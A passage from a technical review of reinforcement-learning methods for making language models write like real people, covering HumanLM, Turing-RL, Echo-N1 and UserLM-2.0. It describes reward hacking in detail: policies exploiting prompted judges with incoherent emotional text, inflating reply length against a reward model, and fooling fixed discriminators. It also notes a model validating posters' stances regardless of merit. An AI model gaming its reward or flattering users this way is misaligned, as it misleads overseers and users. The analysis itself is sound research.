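- Before seeing the models' replies, participants had to describe their own reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style. This may have encouraged them to judge similarity by the same six aspects that HumanLM had trained on.
- The conference abstract gives 37 participants, exactly a third of 111. It may be an earlier count. But the task form had a note for people who had already taken part, so some of the 111 could be repeat sessions, which would make the significance tests too optimistic.
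- The study left out SFT. It shows that HumanLM did better than an untrained model and ordinary GRPO, but it doesn't test the claim that state alignment beats imitation.

Some of HumanLM's success on Reddit may also come from simply siding with the poster. The model card for the released version, snap-stanford's *humanlm-opinion*, includes a sample reply to someone who wants a niece to pay for stolen perfume. The model's reasoning concludes that "the response should validate their stance", and the reply takes the poster's side. If most commenters side with the poster, a model that always did so would get most stances right without modeling the individual user. Comparing HumanLM with a model told to always support the poster would show how much of its success this strategy explains.

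### The released model in chatbot conversations

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested HumanLM-Opinion as a simulated chatbot user. Only 1.4% of its conversations passed the paper's naturalness test, the lowest rate of any simulator compared. A conversation passed if at least one of three trained classifiers gave it at least a 50% chance of being real. For ordinary assistant models prompted to act as users, between 2.1% and 10.2% of conversations passed.

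It was also much wordier than real users, using a median of 315 words for each goal it conveyed, compared with their 34. Half of its turns conveyed no goal. Even when the task had only one goal, it mentioned that goal in just 56% of conversations.

HumanLM-Opinion had been trained to write one comment on a long Reddit post, using a detailed profile of the commenter, but here it had to ask a chatbot for something over several turns. Gul and colleagues put the task under "Interests" in the profile and marked the demographics, values, communication style and statistics as missing. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the model card's recommended 0.4. They had little choice of model, because Wu and colleagues hadn't released the versions trained on the other datasets.

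The result is therefore good evidence against using HumanLM-Opinion as a general user simulator. The comparison didn't include Qwen3-8B, the model HumanLM started from, so it is only weak evidence about the training method and can't show whether the training made the model less natural.

The two evaluations also rank HumanLM and UserLM-8B, the simulator trained on real users' messages, in opposite orders. On Humanual's chatbot data, HumanLM scored 6.08 and UserLM-8B 2.47. In the later test, 50.2% of UserLM-8B's conversations passed for natural. Both evaluations drew on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, but they tested different versions of HumanLM. A model can evidently be better than another at predicting what a user will say and still sound much less like a user, so neither score can substitute for the other.

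### Rewarding consistency with a persona

A judge can also score whether a simulated person stays in character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated therapy patients, students and casual conversation partners in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated patients with depression often seemed cured after a few turns, and simulated students could be talked into a learning style that was easier to teach. A counselling or teaching model trained on such simulators could look successful even if it did its job badly.

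They defined three measures. One checks each line against the assigned persona, another looks for contradictions with earlier lines, and the last asks questions about the persona and checks whether the answers still fit as the conversation goes on. The measures can disagree. In casual conversation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 for not contradicting itself but only 0.62 for matching its persona.

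Training used the persona measure, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each line fitted the persona. The 8-billion-parameter model was then trained on these verdicts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO was developed. Consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These are relative gains, so they would have taken the scores from 0.62 to roughly 0.98, from 0.82 to 0.99 and from 0.66 to 0.90, respectively.

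The evaluation did not compare the models' replies with real human replies. Language models wrote both sides of every conversation, and GPT-4o mini wrote the patients' personas. The SFT baseline also learned from model-written dialogue, so its lower score is not evidence about imitating people. Human raters agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other, but they were rating consistency, not whether a real patient or student would talk that way.

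A simulated patient can easily get a high consistency score without being realistic, for example by mentioning their anxiety in every line or never responding to anything the counsellor says. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their reward may penalise justified changes. If the judge counts recovery as inconsistency, the simulated patient could never feel better, even with excellent counselling.

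## Turing-RL: a judge asked which reply the real person wrote

HumanLM's judge compares a reply with the one the person gave, and a persona judge compares it with a description of the person. Wang and colleagues wanted a reward that would accept anything the person could plausibly have said. Their method, Turing-RL, is based on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell its answers from a person's. The judge reads a user's earlier messages and two replies to the same context, one from the user and one from the policy, and rates which one the user wrote.

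Turing-RL is the main evidence that training on an LLM judge's score can make replies harder to tell from a person's. In a test with 360 participants, its replies passed for the real user's more often than those of a model trained only with SFT, both in chatbot conversations and on Reddit. The evidence that Turing-RL beats other rewards is much weaker. Its best result, a 57% win rate in chatbot conversations, also suggests that the policy overshot, since a perfect imitation would win 50%.

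### How the judge reaches a rating

The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether it responds to a plausible part of the conversation, whether it does what this user would probably be trying to do, and whether its style and length are the user's. It then takes off up to 0.75 points for each of four faults, which are copying, speaking from the wrong person's position, attacking a claim nobody made, and sounding like an assistant. Each reply ends up with between 0 and 3 points. The difference between the two totals gives a rating s from 1 (definitely the real reply) to 7 (definitely the generated one), and the reward is

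$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

| Points for the generated reply minus points for the real one | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | 1 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| −1 to −0.25 | 3 | 0.33 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 or more | 7 | 0.67 |

The instructions list specific habits to penalise, including overused dashes, stacked sarcastic questions and unexplained abbreviations such as "'em". Some are presumably tricks that earlier versions of the policy picked up, since few people would think to ban "'em" in advance.

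In a training example from the appendix, a user asked a chatbot where rain comes from, and the chatbot explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user replied "is it safe to drink the rain", while the policy wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real reply 2.8 points and the policy's 2.0, which led to a rating of 3 and a reward of 0.33. Style accounted for most of the difference, with 1.0 for the real reply and 0.3 for the policy's. The judge wrote that this user consistently types in lowercase and often omits question marks.

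That isn't true. The judge could see seven earlier messages from this user. Five began with a capital letter and six ended with a question mark. The policy's reply matched both habits more closely than the real reply did. The judge may have inferred the user's style from the real reply, or it may treat careless typing as a sign of a human. If it's the second, training would push the policy to type more carelessly than its users do. One example can't show how common such mistakes are, but Wang and colleagues printed this one to illustrate the method, not to show a failure.

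The real reply also affects the reward less than the comparison suggests. The instructions tell the judge to evaluate each reply independently before comparing them, and all the candidates in a GRPO group are compared with the same real reply. If the judge follows the instructions, a strong real reply lowers every candidate's result by about the same amount, so the candidates' order depends on their own points. As intended, the policy doesn't have to predict what the person said, but the reward becomes close to a fixed score for each reply. A policy maximizes a fixed score by producing only the top-scoring replies.

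### The cap and the length penalty

Wang and colleagues capped the rating at 5 because a reply that looks substantially "more human" than a human's is probably exploiting the judge. They saw this in preliminary runs but don't describe the replies.

The cap removes the incentive to raise a rating from 5 to 7, but the policy still gains by beating the real reply, since a 5 earns 0.67 and a tie earns 0.5. A policy that imitated the user perfectly couldn't average more than 0.5. Its replies would be interchangeable with the real ones, so it would get a 3 as often as a 5, and a 2 as often as a 6. The rewards for 3 and 5 average 0.5, but those for 2 and 6 average only 0.42 because the cap cuts the reward for a 6.

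In the earlier example, 40% of people give reply A, 35% give B and 25% give C. Suppose the judge finds the more common of two replies slightly more human. It rates the policy's reply 5 if it is more common than the real one, 4 if they are the same and 3 if it is less common. A policy that imitates people perfectly then earns an average reward of 0.50, while one that always says A earns 0.60. Lowering the cap to 4 wouldn't fix this, because the perfect imitation would earn 0.45 and the policy that always says A would earn 0.50.

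A length penalty is the other safeguard. With r as the generated reply's length divided by the real one's, it is

$$p = \min\left(\lambda_{\text{short}} \max\left(0, \frac{r_{\min} - r}{r_{\min}}\right) + \lambda_{\text{long}} \max\left(0, \frac{r - r_{\max}}{r_{\max}}\right),\; p_{\text{cap}}\right)$$

On the chat data, a reply between 60% and 140% of the real reply's length has no length penalty. A reply twice as long as the real one loses 0.09, and one that is 30% as long loses 0.20. On the Reddit data, the range without a penalty is narrower, from 80% to 110%.

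Even small deductions like these can have a large effect on training. The judge's rating can produce only five different rewards and each group has only four candidates, so ties must be fairly common. When all four candidates get the same rating, only the length penalty separates their rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even a small difference into full-sized advantages. The policy has no access to the real reply's length, so its safest choice is a typical length. The penalty therefore discourages monologues, but it probably also makes the policy's replies more uniform in length than people's.

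### Models and data

The policy, Qwen3-8B, received some of the user's past conversations and a short persona that GPT-5.4 nano had written from them. Wang and colleagues first trained it with SFT on real replies, each preceded by made-up reasoning that might have led to the reply. They then ran GRPO with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model about 50 times the policy's size, as the judge.

The chat data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. The chat test set had 880 replies from 128 users who were not in the training data. The Reddit test set had 267 comments from 102 users in two forums that were left out of training.

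Two other models started from the same SFT checkpoint and were also trained with GRPO, one with a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM and the other with a log-probability reward adapted from Gandhi and colleagues. Differences between the three models should therefore come from their rewards, which makes this comparison cleaner than one across separate papers.

The comparison with SFT alone is harder to interpret because the other models trained on more data. SFT used 3,272 chat examples and 4,264 from Reddit, and reinforcement learning added 4,174 and 4,737 from a separate set of users. The SFT model therefore saw less than half of the data the others did. Some of their advantage could come from the extra examples, and continuing SFT on the same data would have tested this.

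### Ratings from a second judge

For the evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Qwen as the judge and rated each pair in both orders. On a scale where 4 means the judge can't tell which reply the real person wrote, Turing-RL averaged 4.26 on the chat data and 3.78 on Reddit. These were the highest ratings of any model, by a wide margin on the chat data. The paper shows the other models' ratings only on a chart. The similarity reward brought no significant improvement over SFT. GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen, prompted to play the user, did little better than the untrained 8B model because their replies were wordy and hedged. Qwen had been the judge in training, so it was evidently much better at recognising human replies than at writing them.

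Changing the judge guards against tricks that work only on Qwen. But Sonnet rated the replies on the same three criteria, so its ratings can't show whether those criteria capture what makes a reply human. Sonnet's average rating of 4.26 for the policy's chat replies is also reliably above 4, with a margin of error of 0.08. This means Sonnet rated them slightly more human than the real ones, a mild form of the problem the cap was meant to prevent.

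Turing-RL matched the content of real replies about as well as the similarity-trained model, although it wasn't trained for that. Wang and colleagues conclude that making replies indistinguishable from real ones doesn't make their content match less well. But Turing-RL's similarity scores were only about 5 out of 100 on the chat data and 3 on Reddit, in line with HumanLM's 6 on chatbot messages. All of these models rarely say what the person said, so the match had little room to get worse.

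In another version, the policy got only the persona, without the user's past messages. Its Turing ratings were about as good as the full version's, but its replies were less similar to the real ones. Wang and colleagues think the persona captures style well enough for a reply to seem human even when its content doesn't match the real reply. If so, a high rating is weak evidence that a simulated user will want the same things as a real one, which matters when testing an assistant.

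### The human test

Participants recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies, read a user's history and then two replies to a new context. They had to choose which reply the user had written. Each participant did this for ten users and saw replies from only one model. For each model on each dataset, 60 participants made a total of 600 choices, spread over 100 users.

| Model | Win rate on chat data | Win rate on Reddit |
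|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49% ± 6.1 | 41% ± 4.5 |
| Similarity reward | 50% ± 5.5 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5.0 | 50% ± 5.1 |

Wang and colleagues compared the models user by user with permutation tests, which work out how often a difference this large would arise if the two models were equally good. On the chat data, Turing-RL beat SFT by 7.3 points (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward by 7.2 (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat SFT by 8.8 points (p = 0.0095) and was 1.8 points behind the similarity reward (p = 0.61).

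With four tests, a simple correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0125, and only the Reddit result against SFT meets that threshold. The tests also treat the 100 users as independent, although each group of six people judged ten of them. Since different people judged each model, a few unusually sharp or careless participants could have shifted a win rate by several points. The advantage over the similarity reward on the chat data is therefore plausible but not well established.

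On Reddit, the human results contradict Sonnet's. Sonnet's judgments showed no significant improvement from training on the similarity reward, but with human judges the model trained that way had a win rate 11 points higher than the SFT model's and at least as good as Turing-RL's. Wang and colleagues note that participants found Reddit harder, taking 73 seconds per choice versus 51 on the chat data, and suggest treating the human study as a check on broad trends. But random guessing would have given every model a win rate of 50%, and participants chose the SFT model's comments only 41% of the time. They had noticed something wrong with those comments, and training on similarity reduced it.

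Wang and colleagues compared Sonnet's verdict with the majority vote of about six participants for 50 users in each dataset. Sonnet identified the real reply more often in every condition except Turing-RL on the chat data, where the two were about equal. The method favours Sonnet, because it leaves out pairs that Sonnet rated exactly 4, while participants had to choose even when they had no idea. Still, the comparison suggests that the SFT and similarity models' replies on the chat data, despite scores of 49% and 50%, differed from real ones in ways that Sonnet could find and most participants missed.

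### The comparison with log-probability training

Wang and colleagues conclude that Turing-RL produces more human-like replies than log-probability training in both LLM and human evaluations. But they left the log-probability model out of the human evaluation because Sonnet had rated it below the models trained with the other two rewards, so no participant saw its replies.

They had also dropped the method's reply term, which trains the model on the user's own words, because they found training more stable without it. This removed most of what teaches the model to talk like the user.

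The remaining reward depends on the thought and the real reply, but not on the reply the policy writes. The policy can learn to generate more useful thoughts, but it gets no direct training in turning a thought into a reply. In the earlier 911 example, such a model would generate thoughts about injuries more often, but it wouldn't become more likely to ask about them after such a thought.

A Reddit example in the paper fits this explanation. Under a headline about Jared Kushner losing his access to top-secret intelligence, the real user made a one-line joke and the SFT model wrote one short sentence. The log-probability model, which was trained from that SFT model, wrote a four-sentence analysis ending in two questions. If its training had included the reply term, that term would have kept pulling the model back towards the way users write.

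The experiment therefore shows that training on a judge's rating beat a weakened form of log-probability training when another judge scored the replies by the same criteria. The full log-probability method hasn't had a fair test against Turing-RL. On DailyDialog, people chose the full method's replies about as often as the real ones, though the dialogues were simpler and the participants had no user history to compare with. In human evaluation, Turing-RL did beat ordinary SFT, which is also a form of log-probability training, but it had more data.

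We also can't tell whether Turing-RL made real replies less probable, as judge training did on DailyDialog, because Wang and colleagues report log-probabilities only in the training curve of the model trained with log-probability as its reward. They already had the code to compute this quantity, so measuring it for all the models on the test replies would have taken little extra computation. They also generated just one reply per context, at a low temperature of 0.4 or 0.6, so we can't tell how varied the replies would have been.

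### What a win rate above 50% means

If a policy's replies came from exactly the same distribution as the user's, even a skilled evaluator could not tell them apart and would choose the policy's reply half the time on average. A win rate reliably above or below 50% therefore shows that the two distributions differ. Turing-RL's win rate on the chat data was 57%, with a confidence interval of 52% to 62%. Participants would have found the real reply in 57% of cases if they had picked the one that looked less human to them each time.

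The most likely explanation is that the policy's replies fit people's idea of a user better than real users' replies do. In the example with replies A, B and C, suppose that participants always pick the more typical of two replies and toss a coin when the two are the same. A policy that always outputs A beats the real reply 60% of the time and wins half of the remaining 40%, which are ties, so its win rate is 80%. The perfect imitation gets only 50%, because it sometimes outputs C when the real person said A.

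The chat results show signs of this. Sonnet also rated how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and how well it suited the user, and on the chat data Turing-RL scored higher than the real replies. People who talk to chatbots often change the subject. In one chat example from Wang and colleagues, the real user does this, but every model sticks to the chatbot's last answer. Similarly, in the rain example, the policy took up the chatbot's offer, while the user asked about something more practical. An assistant tested on simulated users like these would face too few abrupt changes of subject.

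Careless evaluators who choose at random pull every win rate towards 50%. This can make a poor imitation look perfect, but it can't explain a win rate of 57%. Some of the excess over 50% could still be luck, because few people judged each model.

For a companion chatbot, seeming slightly more human than the average person may be harmless or even welcome. But a user simulator's replies should be picked as the real ones 50% of the time, and a reward that gives extra credit for beating the real reply pushes that rate higher. A prompted judge won't correct the overshoot, because its standard for a typical user stays the same as the policy changes. A classifier retrained on the policy's latest replies could learn that overly attentive users are usually fake. Gul and colleagues used such a classifier after finding that a prompted judge didn't reliably encourage realistic behaviour.

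## Replacing the prompted judge with a trained classifier: Echo-N1 and UserLM-2.0

Researchers can train a classifier on labelled examples of human and machine text and use its output as the reward, instead of asking a language model whether a reply sounds human. Such a classifier, or discriminator, learns the differences from data, so nobody has to describe in a prompt how people talk. Two projects turned to discriminators after getting poor results from prompted judges: *Echo-N1*, a companion-chat model that the company NatureSelect described in late 2025, and UserLM-2.0, a user simulator that Gul and colleagues released in October 2026.

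A discriminator isn't automatically safe to train against. In the UserLM-2.0 experiments, training against a fixed discriminator led to less natural conversations than training against either of two prompted judges. Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps worked far better, but a classifier trained on the finished simulator's output could still identify most of its conversations as simulated.

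### A judge that took rambling for emotion

NatureSelect wanted a model that chats like a friend. Its team first prompted frontier models to judge whether a person or an AI had written each line, and rewarded the policy for lines judged human. The reward kept rising while the policy's lines grew strange.

The appendix prints one of them. The speaker dismisses "secular morality", repeatedly tells the listener that they are free, loved, brave and a hero, and trails off into "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled this human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its rationale was that people overcome by emotion repeat themselves and lose the thread, so the flaws showed that the text was authentic, even though the judging prompt had listed logical breaks as a sign of AI. If a judge can attribute any oddity to strong emotion, the policy can produce many kinds of flawed text and still be scored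 as human.

The team collected outputs like this one and tested several judges on them, as well as on a set of ordinary lines.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary lines | Accuracy on hacked lines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained classifier, line only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
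| Trained classifier, line and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Since a model wrote all of the hacked lines, tossing a coin would get half of them right, and the three frontier models did worse than that. On the ordinary lines, the prompted judges were at or below 50%, which is also no better than chance if half of those lines were human. (The team doesn't give the split.)

The judge's low accuracy was probably due in part to its prompt, which described human text as coherent and fluent, and AI text as stiff and full of logical breaks. In casual chat the opposite is often true, because people write in fragments and language models write in tidy sentences. A judge that followed the prompt could easily score below 50%. The team reports only a moderate effort at prompt engineering, so we can't tell from these results whether a better prompt would have worked. The trained classifiers also had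 the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the kind of text they were tested on.

### Two trained classifiers, one of them hacked

NatureSelect's classifiers were language models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a label. Their human examples came from pairs of annotators who chatted over four or five days. Curators then corrected typing errors and removed verbal tics, so the classifiers learned to recognise a cleaned-up version of human chat. Training a policy on their labels therefore does not reward it for reproducing those errors and tics.

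The classifier given only the line recognised about 91% of both ordinary and hacked lines, but it failed badly as a reward. The policy learned to write lines that sounded natural but made no sense in the conversation, which the classifier couldn't penalise because it wasn't given the conversation.

The team therefore added two kinds of training example. They made the first by replacing the last reply in a human dialogue with a model's. They made the second by swapping the last user messages of two dialogues, so that each reply followed the wrong message. To classify these examples correctly, the classifier had to check whether a reply fitted what came before it.

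According to the team, the resulting classifier was the only one usable for reinforcement learning. But it caught just 31.3% of the hacked lines, about as many as Claude did with a prompt, and the team doesn't explain the drop. The hacked set may have been small, since all the percentages are consistent with a set of 96 lines. The classifier with the better test results was the one that failed when used to train the policy. Testing a classifier on old tricks only shows whether it catches those tricks, and a policy can develop new ones during training.

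The same thing happened with Echo-N1's other reward, for empathy. The team fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model that gives each reply a single score, and it picked the better of two replies in 98% of test pairs. A 32-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning got 93% on a stricter version of the test, which required the right answer with the replies in both orders. During training, WorldPM gave longer replies higher scores, and within a few steps the policy's replies grew to the maximum length. The better replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, so length was a good clue to quality until training against WorldPM's scores began to increase it. Training with the reasoning judge stayed stable.

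Two changes to WorldPM's reward delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. One scored each reply against a fixed reference reply, which moved the start of the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The other turned the score into a win or loss.

It is hard to say how human Echo-N1 sounds. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, the base model scored 2.85, the SFT model 3.08 and Echo-N1 3.12, so reinforcement learning added little to the gain from SFT. A panel of four language models gave Echo-N1 21.7 out of 30 for naturalness and the base model 13.7. But the team had argued that general-purpose language models can't judge how human a reply sounds, and the panel didn't rate the SFT model.

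### How UserLM-2.0 was trained

UserLM-2.0 receives a short description of what a user wants, such as topics for a cybersecurity workshop, and plays that user in a conversation with a chatbot. Gul and colleagues took about 199,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out any with only one user message. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on most of these with SFT, then ran GRPO on tasks from another 10,000. For each task, the policy held eight conversations with Qwen3.5-9B, and each conversation earned a single reward:

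$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times \left(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\right)$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies the task description, repeats itself word for word or starts writing the chatbot's lines, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user mentions. The termination term adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once all the sub-goals have come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early.

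A prompted judge still scores coverage, and this score rewards saying more, as the completeness score did in the DailyDialog experiment. A simulator could get the maximum coverage score by paraphrasing its whole task description in the first message. To make this harder, the researchers gave the simulator a vaguer description than the one the judge used.

The naturalness term comes from the discriminator, a 395-million-parameter classifier built on ModernBERT-Large and about a twentieth of the simulator's size. It reads the task description and all the user's messages, and the conversation scores 1 if the classifier gives it more than a 50% chance of being real. The researchers left out the chatbot's messages because the real and simulated conversations involved different chatbots, so the chatbot's style always revealed which conversations were simulated.

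After every 25 training steps, they retrained the discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the examples involved tasks from the latest 25 steps and half came from earlier in training.

Researchers tried this kind of adversarial training on dialogue models as early as 2017, but according to Gul and colleagues, the field largely abandoned it once large language models arrived.

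### The naturalness rewards compared

To see what the retraining contributed, Gul and colleagues trained other versions of the simulator with a different naturalness reward or none. One version used a discriminator that they trained only once, at the start. Two others used Qwen3.5-9B as a prompted judge. In one, it rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and in the other, it tried to pick the real conversation out of a pair.

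The table below shows how many conversations passed the naturalness test and the average score from each of the test's three detectors. HumanLM-Opinion had passed this test only 1.4% of the time. Two of the detectors are classifiers of the same type as the discriminator. The researchers trained one on the output of the simulator under test and the other on a mixture of output from all the simulators. The third detector is Pangram, an existing product for detecting AI text.

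| Version | Passed | Detector for this simulator | Detector for all simulators | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Judge rating 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Judge picking the real one | 24.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
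| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

Without a naturalness reward, the pass rate fell from 68.2% to 42.0%, while coverage rose from 76% to 90%. So rewarding only the other qualities made the simulator write less like real users.

Rewarding naturalness with either of the prompted judges or the fixed discriminator made the simulator even less natural than it was with no such reward. With the judges, average message length eventually reached up to 400 words. Among the saved versions of each model with at least 85% coverage, the researchers tested the one whose message lengths and number of turns were closest to real users', which should have limited the loss of naturalness in the tested models.

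These were weak judges, though. Before training, the one that compared pairs picked the real conversation 71% of the time with the best of ten candidate prompts, so its true accuracy was probably lower. The rating judge was off by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Gul and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are ineffective for naturalness and discourage their use, but an experiment with one 9-billion-parameter judge can't establish that. Wang and colleagues' judge, which did make replies harder to tell from a person's, was over 40 times larger and was used with a cap and a length penalty.

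The evidence for retraining is much less confounded, because the fixed and retrained versions used the same type of classifier and the same starting data. The pass rate was 11.3% for the fixed version and 71.8% for the retrained one.

### Why a discriminator's score goes out of date

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) derives what the best possible discriminator would output. Suppose half of its examples come from people, with distribution p, and half from the policy π. If D(y) is the probability it gives to text y being human, training on the log score maximises, for each y,

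$$p(y)\log D(y) + \pi(y)\log\left(1 - D(y)\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The discriminator's odds that a person wrote a text equal how often people write it divided by how often the policy does. A reply therefore scores low if the policy writes it more often than people do and high if the policy writes it less often, however common it is among people.

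The earlier example with replies A, B and C shows why this makes a useful reward, and why it doesn't last. Suppose the policy currently gives C too rarely. (The policy's numbers are invented.)

| Reply | People | Policy at first | Discriminator's score | Policy later | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
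| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

At first the scores correctly push the policy towards C. But if the discriminator stays fixed, C keeps its score of 0.71 however often the policy gives it. A policy that always gives C then averages 0.71, while one that copies people averages only 0.52. As *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) notes, the objective is linear in the generator's distribution when the discriminator is fixed, so training against it has the same flaw as maximising any other fixed score.

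Retraining the classifier updates the ratios. Once the policy produces C 65% of the time, C's score drops to 0.28, and the policy can score higher by producing A and B more often. If the policy matched people exactly, every reply would score 0.5, and it could not raise its score by favoring any of them.

The three-reply example leaves out another difficulty with real text. The formula doesn't cover texts that neither people nor the policy produced in the training examples, so the discriminator's score for them is a guess. A policy can find such gaps quickly. In Gul and colleagues' early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The discriminator had learned to recognise the SFT model's conversations, and the simulator's new ones were presumably unlike anything the SFT model usually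 wrote. In the later comparison, the simulator trained against a fixed discriminator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled the discriminator.

In theory, a fixed discriminator could be enough if its score were scaled correctly relative to the KL penalty. The earlier calculation showed that the human distribution is the optimum when the reward is β log(p/π_ref). A perfect discriminator trained on the reference model's samples gives log(p/π_ref) as its log-odds, so the reward would have to be those log-odds multiplied by β. If they were used unscaled with UserLM-2.0's β of 0.001, the optimum would multiply each reply's reference probability by (p/π_ref)^1000, and almost all of the probability would go to the reply with the highest p/π_ref. Even with the right scaling, the discriminator would have to be accurate on texts it had never seen.

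Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out what happens in the opposite case, where the discriminator is always perfectly up to date. If the reward is the discriminator's probability, the policy's average reward becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,D^*(y) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y \frac{\left(p(y) - \pi(y)\right)^2}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when the policy matches people. In the example, the policy receives 0.480 at first and 0.419 after it has quickly shifted to C. Like the kernel scores, the reward now depends on the whole distribution, even though the policy receives it one reply at a time.

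Other rewards computed from the discriminator's output correspond to other measures of distance. For example, rewarding the log-odds amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence. Damani and colleagues chose the plain probability because it stays between 0 and 1, so a single extreme score can't dominate an update.

UserLM-2.0 lies between these two cases. Its discriminator was up to 25 steps out of date, and its reward was either 0 or 1. In the example, C would get 1 and the other replies 0 until the discriminator was retrained, after which A and B would get 1 and C would get 0. A policy could alternate like this for a long time. Keeping old conversations in the discriminator's training data helps, because without them the policy could return to a trick that the discriminator no longer detected. The drawback is that the discriminator then compares people with a mix of past and present policies.

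The retraining worked roughly as intended. Gul and colleagues saved each discriminator and used it to score conversations from every stage of training. Later simulators fooled the earlier discriminators, but conversations from earlier stages were recognised as simulated by the later discriminators. Message lengths and turn counts stayed close to real users', recovering after temporary jumps, whereas they drifted further away under the other naturalness rewards.

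### UserLM-2.0 is still easy to recognise

UserLM-2.0's final simulator was easier for two of the three detectors to spot than the SFT model it started from. The average score from the detector trained on the simulator's own output fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and the average from the detector trained on all simulators fell from 50.7 to 36.1. Only Pangram's average rose, from 50.7 to 59.2. A conversation passes if any one of the detectors misses it, so the pass rate could still rise slightly, to 71.8%.

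Pangram is the only detector independent of the training recipe, so its result deserves some weight. The other two have the same architecture as the discriminator and were trained on the same collection of real conversations. This should have favoured UserLM-2.0, which was trained throughout to fool classifiers of this type, so its lower scores from them are striking. Pangram also had less of the conversation to work with. To suit its limits, Gul and colleagues gave it only the user's messages up to and including the one that brought the total above 100 words. In a longer conversation, Pangram's score therefore reflects how the opening is written but not whether the user behaves like a person later on.

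The detectors gave very different scores to a version trained without the coverage and termination rewards. Its pass rate of 81.2% was the highest of any simulator, and its Pangram average of 78.8 was close to the 85.1 for real users. But the detector trained on its output gave its conversations an average of only 2.7.

A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning made the conversations more alike. Each conversation may look human on its own but share habits with the others that a classifier can learn from a few thousand examples. The researchers could test this by measuring how much the four conversations they already ran for each task differ from each other.

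According to the theory, a freshly trained detector should give an average score of 50 to a simulator that matches real users. The score of 9.4 is far below that, and the SFT model's 25.3 was closer. Gul and colleagues say that reinforcement learning made the simulator better at its task "without sacrificing its naturalness", and that closing the remaining gap to real conversations is an open challenge. The pass rate supports the first claim, but two of the three detectors don't.

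The main gain was in task completion. Coverage rose from 76% with SFT to 88%, and the share of conversations that the simulated user ended properly rose from 62.5% to 82.8%. The share of conversations that covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly and passed the quality and naturalness tests rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. The retrained discriminator let the other rewards improve task performance without the fall in pass rate that they caused on their own.

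Some of the simulator's behavior also became more like that of real users. Messages that mentioned none of the task's goals fell from 18.6% to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% for real users. Messages that only repeated earlier information made up 33.0%, almost exactly the human figure. The simulator became slightly wordier, however, with its median rising from 54 to 59 words per goal, compared with 34 for real users. It was least convincing on complicated tasks, where its pass rate fell from 95% with one sub-goal to 53% with seven.

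No people judged the conversations. Gul and colleagues argue that human judgement is expensive and depends on how well annotators can spot AI text, but even a small study would have shown whether people can see the patterns the detectors picked up. They also didn't report the log-probability of real users' messages, which would have been an informative check because UserLM-2.0 and its SFT model are the same size and got the same input.

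### Discriminators in stories, bug fixes and puzzles

Damani and colleagues used a discriminator to constrain another reward. The policy's reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written the output, multiplied by 1 if the output passed a check and by 0 if it failed.

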